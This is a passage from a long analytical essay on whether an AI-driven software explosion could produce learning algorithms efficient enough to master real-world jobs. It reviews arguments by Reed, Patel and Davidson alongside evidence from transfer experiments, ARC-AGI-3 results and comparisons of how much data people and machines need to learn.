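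Reed doubts that isolated researchers could invent a better learning algorithm. He asks how they would judge which of two algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on, like the problems humans faced as their ability to learn evolved. A company could give both algorithms an unfamiliar programming language, a new branch of mathematics and a game that neither had seen, and measure how quickly each improved. But the winner might still be the worse learner in a hospital or a sales office, and the company would have no easy way to find out. Reed claims only that it is "not clear" to him how isolated researchers could make the comparison. Davidson's view in Forethought that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent it depends partly on researchers being able to make that comparison.

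In his interview with Transformer, Reed went further, saying that data needs would slow AI research itself. He argued that the work takes many skills people learn from experience, including judging which experiments are worth running, coordinating dozens of projects, operating huge computing clusters and making chips. He imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that an AI company would need months of such recordings to start with, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such delays would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

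The TSMC example is about how fast AI could expand its hardware after a software-only explosion, which doesn't itself involve making chips. The other skills matter to the software loop, but people use them inside AI companies, which can record their own staff. Reed's essay makes a similar exception for coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, because an AI company can be its own customer for these. The best support for a delay to the software loop is his suspicion that automated researchers would be especially poor at inventing new paradigms because they would have few examples to learn from, though he offers no measurement of this.

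Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the further point that the tasks in an economy may change as AI takes some of them over. A company might then be unable to collect practice data for the next set of jobs until it has automated the current ones. This would force companies to deploy AI in stages, but those stages could still come after a software explosion.

An AI company could also recreate parts of the economy, for example by building its own factories and putting cameras and motion sensors on the workers. Reed accepts that this may happen, but counts it as another form of involvement with the real world because it would be slow and expensive. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he doubts the world will look remotely normal in 50 years.

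### Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion

Reed says AI companies lack the data, while Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on the models' lack of continual learning, meaning that they can't learn from the work they already do. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he complained that language models don't improve with experience as an employee does. A model may pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written notes.

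If developers solved it, Patel argued, AI could improve explosively without further algorithmic advances. Copies of one model would learn different jobs throughout the economy, and the developer would combine what they learned. A single model could in effect learn every job in the world this way, whereas a human accountant cannot acquire a colleague's experience by merging memories. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

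In Patel's account, the explosion comes from deployment, but it first requires a new learning method. Automated AI researchers might find that method. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes a similar reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave even odds that such learning would arrive by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that today's models are worse than people at judging their own work and learning from each example, but that these are differences of degree and both abilities are improving.

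In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected Kokotajlo's order of events. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. This is an intuition about research, and a system that learns poorly from experience might still be good at designing and testing algorithms. Patel expected continual learning to arrive in stages and reach human level in another five to ten years.

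Patel's later essays explain why deployment has taught models so little. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Because models learn so inefficiently, a single workplace produces too little data to teach them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that models need tasks they can repeat as well as results they can check. A thousand copies of a model can work on the same software bug, but nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to learn which decision won it. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's compute goes to serving users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

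Cursor, a programming tool, is an exception. Its code-completion model learns from over 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits programmers will accept. For more varied work, Patel describes a technique called on-policy self-distillation. A copy of a model that has worked on a project for a week has useful information in its temporary memory. The developer trains the original model to make the same predictions as the experienced copy, so that the lessons become permanent. The method doesn't need an automatic grader, but it does need the experienced copy to have learned the right lessons. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, a user might start this kind of update by giving a week's work a thumbs up.

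How explosive the process would be depends on how much each additional copy would learn. A reader commenting on the December essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast quoted Patel as expecting diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less. Patel thought the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If mistakes fell in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power −0.3, for instance, each tenfold increase in copies would roughly halve them. The reader replied that many jobs have a long tail of rare problems, so even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would find something new.

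Patel has changed his mind about how much continual learning would favor the leading developer. In December 2025 he expected no runaway leader, since rivals would soon copy the first successful version. By August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expected the advantage of being ahead to grow, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Companies would then feel pressure to release their best models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before the public release, and under continual learning such a delay would give a competitor four months of extra experience. Rivals might still catch up by training on the leading model's answers. Two months before *8 Predictions*, Patel had given this as the reason that developers of open models lag the leaders by only about four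 months.

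## The reply that an explosion would produce a better learner

In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson accepts much of what Reed and Patel believe about current AI, including that with today's training methods, AI companies would need millions of records of people doing each job. But he doesn't expect them to use today's methods, because a software-only explosion would make AI superhuman at AI research, and such AI could then design a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. A system using that algorithm would need about as much experience of a job as a human learner does, and the experience could be just as messy. Davidson thinks companies could gather that much within months.

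The explosion therefore wouldn't have to teach AI any job except AI research. In the earlier formula for skill, E × (D + wR), the explosion would raise sample efficiency (E), and companies would then raise D by collecting direct records of each job. Reed's point that greater efficiency is useless without relevant data might hold inside the datacentre, but it would no longer apply once companies began collecting that data.

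### A trained model and the algorithm that trains it

A learning algorithm uses data to produce a trained model with a particular skill. AlphaZero's algorithm produced a chess player when trained on chess and a Go player when trained on Go. The chess player can't play Go, but the same algorithm works for both games. Davidson makes the same point about people. A physicist can't step into a doctor's job, but the abilities that let people master physics also let people master medicine. He thinks learning algorithms usually carry over to new fields, as long as they don't look highly specialised to the field where researchers developed them.

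If Davidson is right, Reed's evidence proves less than it seems to. The uneven abilities of language models, and the engineer who spends a week correcting one failure, show that trained models carry over poorly to new tasks. Davidson agrees, and considers this a strong argument against expecting the model that the explosion produces to do every job immediately. But a learning algorithm that researchers developed on programming tasks might learn law quickly from a few hundred legal cases, even if the model it had produced from programming data knew no law.

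### The comparison with human evolution

Davidson gives the human brain as an example. Natural selection shaped it for lives such as hunting on the savanna, yet people use it to read, do abstract mathematics and work in every modern occupation. Those abilities were a by-product, but AI companies would aim for them deliberately, by measuring how well each method carried over to new work and changing the ones that failed.

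Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the human genome is too small to hold billions of years of learned detail. He is answering the objection that evolution was itself a kind of training, so that a person starts life with the benefit of all that data. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the measures of error that learning reduces), while the learning itself still happens within a lifetime. This supports Davidson's case, because it suggests that a compact set of instructions is enough to specify a very efficient learner.

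But natural selection produced learning in a great many species, and only one of them does string theory. Evidently, a learner that suits one way of life doesn't usually carry over this widely. People also invented writing, schools and modern jobs, and they kept the versions that other people could learn, so some of the fit between the brain and modern work comes from the design of the work. And human ancestors learned in the real world, which is why Reed uses evolution as an example for his own side. The comparison shows that a broadly capable learner is possible, but not that researchers could develop one mainly on digital tasks.

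### Four routes to sample efficiency

The improvement would have to be very large, for physical skills such as driving as well as for text. Patel points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience.

Davidson describes four ways an explosion might close the gap, and expects some combination to work. The most direct is to find **better algorithms for training a model from scratch**. Researchers could change the network's design, the loss function, or how the model updates on each example, so that it learns more from each one. An explosion would compress many years of this work into one year.

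Merely enlarging today's models would not be enough. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs, gives a model's error at predicting text as

error = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of training tokens, and L₀, A and B are constants. The exponents α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the total error. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel, who gives the figure as about 10, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether. A reader replied at the Dwarkesh Podcast that error at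 predicting text may not track skill at real tasks, so a small reduction in error could still bring a large improvement in learning.

Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, and he is unsure whether this route would reach human level. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but not that it would be cheap to discover. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert commented on Patel's essay that discovering it might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods.

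Software progress could also continue without improving sample efficiency, because researchers measure that progress by the compute it saves. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses an estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. The estimate relies on Chinchilla scaling and implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman doubts the estimate, but it illustrates how a learner could save compute by using far more experience. An explosion would yield the learner that Davidson describes only if companies chose to pursue sample efficiency, which he thinks they would have strong incentives to do.

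**In-context learning** happens while a model is working, without any change to its parameters. If a user shows a model ten invoices and how the firm classifies them, the model can often classify an eleventh. Davidson considers this much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, although it is less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods. He expects the full version to require "neuralese", in which a model stores its intermediate thoughts as internal numerical patterns instead of words. A model learning a job could then form new concepts it had no words for. He thinks this will probably work, but that it may take an architectural change as large as the introduction of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

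In this case, the distinction between model and algorithm is much less clear. When a model learns in context, its parameters act as the learning algorithm, but they also come from training, and Davidson agrees that trained networks carry over poorly. A model that learned how to learn by training on programming sessions might learn badly in a hospital. In a footnote, Davidson calls in-context learning "a bit of an in-between case". His examples of algorithms that carried over therefore support this route less than they support better training from scratch.

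With **self-generated data**, the learner would need as much data as before but would have to collect less of it from the real world. An AI system could watch an accounts department for a week, write thousands of variations on the cases it had seen, and practise on those. Davidson also mentions detailed simulations of whole workflows, which he considers more speculative. One of his examples is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. He concedes that models often learn less effectively from AI-generated data than from human data, and that with current methods, purely synthetic data often produces worse results than a mixture containing some human data.

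In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an AI system has to keep correcting its approximations as it works. Their argument counts against practising on invented cases, but it is compatible with Davidson's larger claim, because the learner Davidson describes would keep learning in the workplace.

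If deep learning turned out to have a hard limit on sample efficiency, companies could have their AI researchers pursue many ideas for **an entirely new paradigm** in parallel. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have already left leading AI companies to find alternatives. It covers approaches including world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Davidson gives no particular reason to think any of these would succeed, and testing each one would use some of the fixed stock of chips.

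Having several routes makes success more likely. If four routes each had a 40% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 87%. But the chance would be lower for these routes, because they all require AI researchers who can invent better learning methods and recognise them.

### Whether poor learners could invent a good one

A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter agreed that algorithms carry over better than models, but doubted that an explosion would come before a better learner. Human researchers learn to judge which experiments are worth running from a few examples, and they have to keep updating that judgement as the field changes. AI systems doing research might therefore need human-level sample efficiency before an explosion could begin, in which case the explosion could not be the source of that efficiency.

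Davidson replies that AI could match people at AI research while still learning less efficiently, because it would run in many copies, think faster and have wider knowledge. In practice, people would keep doing the work for which there was little data. Without those people, AI systems would have to compensate with constant checking, testing and very long deliberation, which would greatly slow research. Davidson also expects automated researchers to have trouble mastering techniques they have just invented, but he thinks this would only slow the explosion.

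He thinks the comparison would later favour AI, because no person can have ten years' experience with a brand-new technique, but thousands of copies of an AI system could practise it at once.

This reply is plausible for learning algorithms because researchers can measure progress on them by counting how many examples an algorithm needs before it performs a new task well. A researcher with mediocre judgement could make a lot of progress by trying many algorithms if each trial took little compute. Judgement would matter much more if a new method showed its value only in very large training runs, because researchers could run few of them.

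Patel had doubted that poor learners could solve the problem, but he has since become more optimistic about the speed of AI progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) stands by his essay on self-improving AI, where he explains why he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

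### How developers would test a learner

Davidson proposes that developers improve an algorithm on one set of digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and repeat until they find one that carries over well. They might start with coding and mathematics, then test it on general computer use, the online game *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and old government IT systems.

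Suppose a company has developed three learning algorithms on programming tasks. It gives each one an unfamiliar accounting package, then a complicated online game, and finally a robot arm that has to pack fragile goods of different shapes. The company measures how many attempts each algorithm needs before it succeeds nine times out of ten. The figures in this table are invented.

| Algorithm | New programming language | Accounting package | Online game | Packing with a real robot |
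|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40,000 | 90,000 | not tested |
| B | 300 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
| C | 200 | 400 | 600 | 60,000 |

Algorithm A is the best at programming, but the accounting test shows that it is too specialised, so the company drops it without using the robot. C beats B on every digital task but fails at packing. The company can then look for the cause, which may be that C relies on undoing a mistake and trying again from exactly the same position. That is possible in software but not after breaking a vase. In the next round, the company could remove the undo function from its digital tasks, so that algorithms with this weakness would fail earlier and more cheaply.

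Davidson argues that if an algorithm carries over between very different digital tasks, that is strong evidence it will also carry over to real-world tasks. How strong the evidence is depends on how the digital tasks differ. Accounting software and an online game look very different, but both give quick results, record everything and let the learner start again. Adding a hundred more tasks with those features would not expose C. Developers can build digital tasks with slow, noisy or unrepeatable results, but they have to know which features matter.

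### Reed's objection and the few real tasks

Reed would expect an isolated company to choose C, because it would have no real and varied problems to compare the learners on. Davidson answers that the company wouldn't be fully isolated. It would have some real tasks for testing, and it could design realistic virtual ones using the internet, paid experts and information from firms that already use its AI. He told Transformer that AI could learn mostly from digital environments. In the magazine's account of the optimists' case, a small sample of human-generated tasks might be enough to confirm that an algorithm carries over. Even on Reed's account, AI companies get some real tasks from the coding and other work they do for themselves.

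Whether a few real tasks are enough depends on how the company uses them. If an algorithm that is poor at real work has a 50% chance of doing well on each of ten real tasks by luck, its chance of doing well on all ten is 1 in 1,024. If the company tests 1,000 such algorithms this way, it should expect about one to pass. If it first uses digital tasks to narrow the 1,000 to five, the chance that at least one of the five passes the real tests is about 0.5%.

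A small sample of real tasks is therefore much more reliable for confirming a choice than for guiding a long search. But Davidson's procedure repeats the real tests in every round. If developers keep adjusting their algorithms to the same ten tasks, those tasks become a target, and Reed's argument from Goodhart's law applies to them too. The company would need new real tasks for each round, and tasks that took a long time would limit how many rounds it could complete during the explosion.

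To prove his case, Davidson would have to show that the algorithms that learn fastest across a wide range of digital tasks usually also learn real work fastest, and that a modest number of fresh real tests would catch the exceptions. Reed would have to show that algorithms like C are common and that small tests can't find or correct their weaknesses. Even then, AI might not have to spread throughout the economy first. A company that needed several hundred real tasks could arrange trials in a few dozen workplaces. This would take time and cooperation, but far less deployment than Reed expects.

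## Whether learning methods and skills carry over from AI research to other work

Davidson's argument depends more on whether learning algorithms carry over to new fields than on whether trained models do. Researchers have reused learning methods across fields many times, and since 2025 several groups have measured how training in mathematics or programming changes a model's scores in other fields.

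### AlphaZero and the Transformer

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used one algorithm, AlphaZero, to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Science*, 2018). They kept the same network design for all three and changed only two settings, the amount of random exploration and the schedule for slowing down learning. They still had to supply each game's rules and a way to represent its positions and moves, and they trained a new network for each game, using 44 million games of self-play for chess, 24 million for shogi and 140 million for Go.

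The algorithm therefore carried over with very little tuning, but it still needed an enormous amount of practice at each game. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 20 years would play 73,000, about a six-hundredth of AlphaZero's total. The comparison is rough because AlphaZero ended up much stronger than any person, but Davidson's argument depends on an algorithm that is as general as AlphaZero's and needs far less practice. The three games are also similar, since each has exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result.

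The Transformer is a better precedent, because text differs more from images, speech and robot control than chess does from Go. Google researchers designed it in 2017 for translation. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and fed these to a nearly unchanged Transformer as if they were words. When trained on 1.3 million labelled images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than older networks of similar size, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. The Transformer had to learn this from data, and overtook the older networks only after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images.

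This suggests that a general method may need more data in a new field than a specialised one. But two months later, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook made Transformers competitive using only the original 1.3 million images. They distorted the images in many ways during training, and they also trained their best version to imitate an older network. Better training methods had replaced most of the extra data. Davidson expects automated researchers to make this kind of improvement.

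Other fields needed large new collections of data too. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. For RT-1, a robot-control model from the same year, Google collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. In each case, engineers could reuse the Transformer network design but needed new data. The Transformer is also famous partly because it worked in so many fields, and most network designs have been less widely useful. Researchers who picked a design in 2017 because it was good at translation could not have been sure it would later suit robots.

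### Training in one field and scores in others

Trained skills carry over much less predictably. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared each with its original version on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen3-14B before | After | Gemma-3-12B before | After |
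|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

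Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, with a median change of about +2 percentage points. Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten, with a median change of about −1. Gemma had also gained little in mathematics, so it had less to carry over. Training on 48,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on CodeContests, another programming test, by less than three points, to 23.6%. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the training, Qwen scored 30.2%, a further gain of 6.6 points from a much smaller amount of direct practice.

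Cheng and colleagues think the training mainly changed which strategies the models preferred. They gave Qwen 240 questions and sampled 16 answers to each. The original model used an average of 3.2 distinct strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.7. Training on mathematics makes a model better at another task if it reinforces a strategy that task needs, and worse if it suppresses one. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers, though the original might have found some of these with more attempts.

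Experiments disagree about whether training in one domain helps in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training in mathematics helped models with puzzles but often made them worse at programming. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training in either mathematics or programming improved the other, partly because the models took more care over unusual cases. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes models that learned to pick the best of several proposed answers. Practice on mathematics made them better at choosing between programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. One explanation it offers is that software tests are less reliable than checks of mathematical answers, since a program with a bug can pass. This result weakens the case that skills learned in AI research will carry over to other work, because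 much of AI research is programming.

An experiment with a much larger model had more consistent results. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The model got partial credit for each requirement it met but scored zero if it broke an existing feature that the tests covered. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the tasks and so has an interest in the result.

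The trained model did better on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. The smallest gain, from 60.1% to 64.8%, was on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as most of the training tasks. On Terminal-Bench 3, whose tasks extend to science, hardware and media, the score rose from 1.4% to 12.1%. On SWE-Marathon, where the projects are complete systems that might take an expert up to 400 hours to build, the model completed five of 20 projects, up from one. Most of these tests were run only once per model, but the combined improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

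Mehta and colleagues also compared what the two versions did on the same tasks. When the original model failed, it was usually close to succeeding. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new software features, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the required tests. On tasks that only the trained version solved, the trained version implemented the whole specification, tested its work against the request, and kept track of what must not change. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a way of finishing work carried over, since the original model already had most of the necessary knowledge.

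Such habits would be useful to an accountant or an engineer, and they are evidence that some of what is learned in one job helps in another. They would help less in a job where the model didn't know enough to do most of the task. Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no programming, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. The dispute between Davidson and Reed depends more on whether skills carry over in the opposite direction, from programming to office work and from there to work away from a computer.

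All these experiments measured what a model could do right after training. To test whether it had also become faster at learning other skills, such as accounting, researchers would have to train it on them and count how many examples it needed.

### How uneven the newest models are

Current models have clear strengths and weaknesses even within digital work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a September 2026 comparison by Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee, which scores models separately on mathematics and software engineering as well as overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores is larger than its four-point overall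 lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the best yet for software engineering, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures.

The same pattern appears in older models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than expected from their overall scores. Two companies with about equally capable models had different strengths, as one would expect if skills depend heavily on what each company chooses to train. But Epoch's scores reflect how hard tasks are for other AI models, so we can't use them to tell whether AI is closer to human professionals in mathematics or in software.

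Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that evaluates AI models, tests them on longer office projects using simulated work that lasts several weeks and involves thousands of source files. Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players. On the standard Elo scale, this means evaluators would prefer Astra's work to GPT-5.6 Sol's about 63% of the time. However, Astra's presentation got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models on presentation.

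Two reviews by Florian Brand and Greg Burnham, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, explain why tests of computer use and office work are hard to interpret. OSWorld, a prominent test of whether AI can operate a computer, consists of relatively simple tasks, many of which a model can do without using the mouse or menus. Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on benchmarks of economically valuable work to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can fully automate that work.

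Paid freelance projects are a stricter test. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 of them, including video games and architectural drawings. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed only 2.5% to a standard a client would accept, although leading models could already solve most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is evidence of how uneven their abilities were in 2025 but only weak evidence of how they would do now.

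Robots have become reliable at some narrow jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts a day would make 40 mistakes a day, and sorting is a small part of making a car.

Homes are harder because each one is different. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots in about 100 homes, together with far more data from other robots and the web. Its robots could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen, though they still made mistakes. The related data helped, so its weight (w) in the earlier formula for skill was clearly above zero, but the company still had to send robots into about 100 homes.

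### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize, provides some of the best evidence for the optimists because it tests how efficiently a player learns something new. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline, so a player who solves a game by trying every possibility gets a low score.

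ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that results depend greatly on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and controls what the model remembers. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table combines ARC Prize's results with those in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games.

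| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
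| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with similar memory features | 38.3% |

All these results date from 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for the two weakest models, and its *Claude Opus 5* gives the score for Opus 5. Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that different settings are acceptable if developers clearly report them and the cost.

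ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public before the launch. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% is the wrong human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

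Astra learned these rules without any change to its parameters, so a model can become good at some tasks without first practising them for long. The result counts against a strong version of Reed's claim that models improve only at what they practise. If OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, though, part of its success would reflect that practice. The effect of the harness also supports Patel's view that memory limits current models. It shows that better engineering can ease the problem when a task lasts hours, but not that it can do so when a job lasts years.

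The games are still very different from most real work. ARC Prize says they have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Astra succeeded largely by writing down each game's rules in a compact, algebra-like notation of its own and planning moves from them. This works well when a few exact rules determine everything, but a shop's customers don't behave that way, and an action that pleased them last month may annoy them now. Of the three invented learning algorithms considered earlier, ARC-AGI-3 could distinguish A from the other two, but it could not distinguish B from C, the algorithm that failed with the real robot.

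### People and machines learning to drive

Driving gives a much less favourable comparison. Patel estimates that self-driving cars need at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, but he counts the teenager's whole life before the first lesson. Somebody who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 93,000 hours by the age of 16. The 20 hours of practice are about a five-thousandth of that, so counting the practice alone would raise Patel's ratio to between 5 million and 50 million.

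Whether to count only the teenager's driving lessons or a whole life of experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. Counting the whole life is better for judging the learning algorithm, because the teenager already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do before the first lesson. Both learners then start from nearly nothing, although a person also inherits whatever evolution built into the brain. But a company that wants AI to learn thousands of jobs will care most about the additional experience each job requires. It could train a model on the general experience once and copy it, whereas every teenager has to spend 16 years acquiring that experience.

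Patel's ratio probably also exaggerates the difference at equal skill. New drivers have many accidents, while a company with thousands of driverless cars needs much of its data to handle dangers that most people meet once in a lifetime. But even if the ratio were a hundred times smaller, people would still be 10 to 100 times as efficient when the comparison includes their earlier lives.

On ARC-AGI-3, AI is the side with more earlier experience. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but leading models have read far more text than any person could. The result shows that extensive earlier training can let an AI learn a new task in few actions, at least when the task is a small digital game. It doesn't show that AI can gain its earlier knowledge as efficiently as a child does.

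### Whether models now learn from less data

Researchers have made some learning algorithms much more sample-efficient. In 2021 EfficientZero, the game-playing system that Davidson cites, exceeded median human performance on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play per game. Its developers reported that it nearly matched the results of a 2015 DeepMind system while using about 500 times less data. They used one method for all the games, but the games are fast, repeatable and clearly scored.

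There is less evidence for language models, partly because measures of software progress track compute rather than data. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a model could be trained on only 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Patel thinks a person hears and reads about that many tokens before adulthood. The researchers made the models larger, did much more to prevent them from memorising the data, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that this method would need about a fifth as much data as the standard one to predict text with the same error.

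A fivefold gain from fairly simple changes is real progress, but leading models train on at least 50,000 times as many tokens as Patel's figure for a person, so most of the gap would remain. The true gap is smaller because the models also know far more facts than any 18-year-old, though nobody knows how much smaller. Kim and colleagues saved data by using more computation, which suits today's companies better than a company with a fixed stock of chips, unless its automated researchers have already made its use of computation much more efficient.

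Learning within a task has improved more visibly. Because ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted actions, the increase from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for Astra on the same harness partly measures better sample efficiency. This is the in-context route Davidson describes, but so far it works only over short periods and in simple worlds.

The most informative experiment would follow several generations of learning algorithms developed only on digital tasks. Researchers would measure how many hours of experience each one needed to learn jobs its developers had never used for testing, such as repairing appliances or running a small shop. Davidson's case would be much stronger if a tenfold reduction in the experience needed for digital tasks regularly brought close to a tenfold reduction for those jobs, even if every model was incompetent on its first day. Reed's case would be strongest if the algorithms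 matched people on one digital test after another while the experience they needed for real jobs hardly fell.

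## Whether simulation and self-generated data can replace real-world data

An AI system can practice without limit in a simulator, but only on what the simulator's makers put into it. That is enough for chess, because a program can contain all the rules of the game. A simulated restaurant, however, contains only what its programmers believe about diners. If they left out music, an AI system could run the restaurant for a thousand simulated years without learning that real customers hate the music.

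Davidson expects companies to supplement a small amount of real experience with data that AI systems generate themselves, while Reed doubts that this would work for most jobs. How useful such data is depends on what people already know about the task.

| Rules of the task | Examples | What simulated practice can teach | What must come from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known completely | Board games, mathematics, much of programming | Nearly everything | What users want from the result |
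| Known, but costly to compute | Chemistry, materials, flight | As much as the available chips allow | Measurements to check the approximations |
| Unknown until somebody observes them | Much of biology, markets, organisations | Skills that don't depend on the missing facts | The missing facts |

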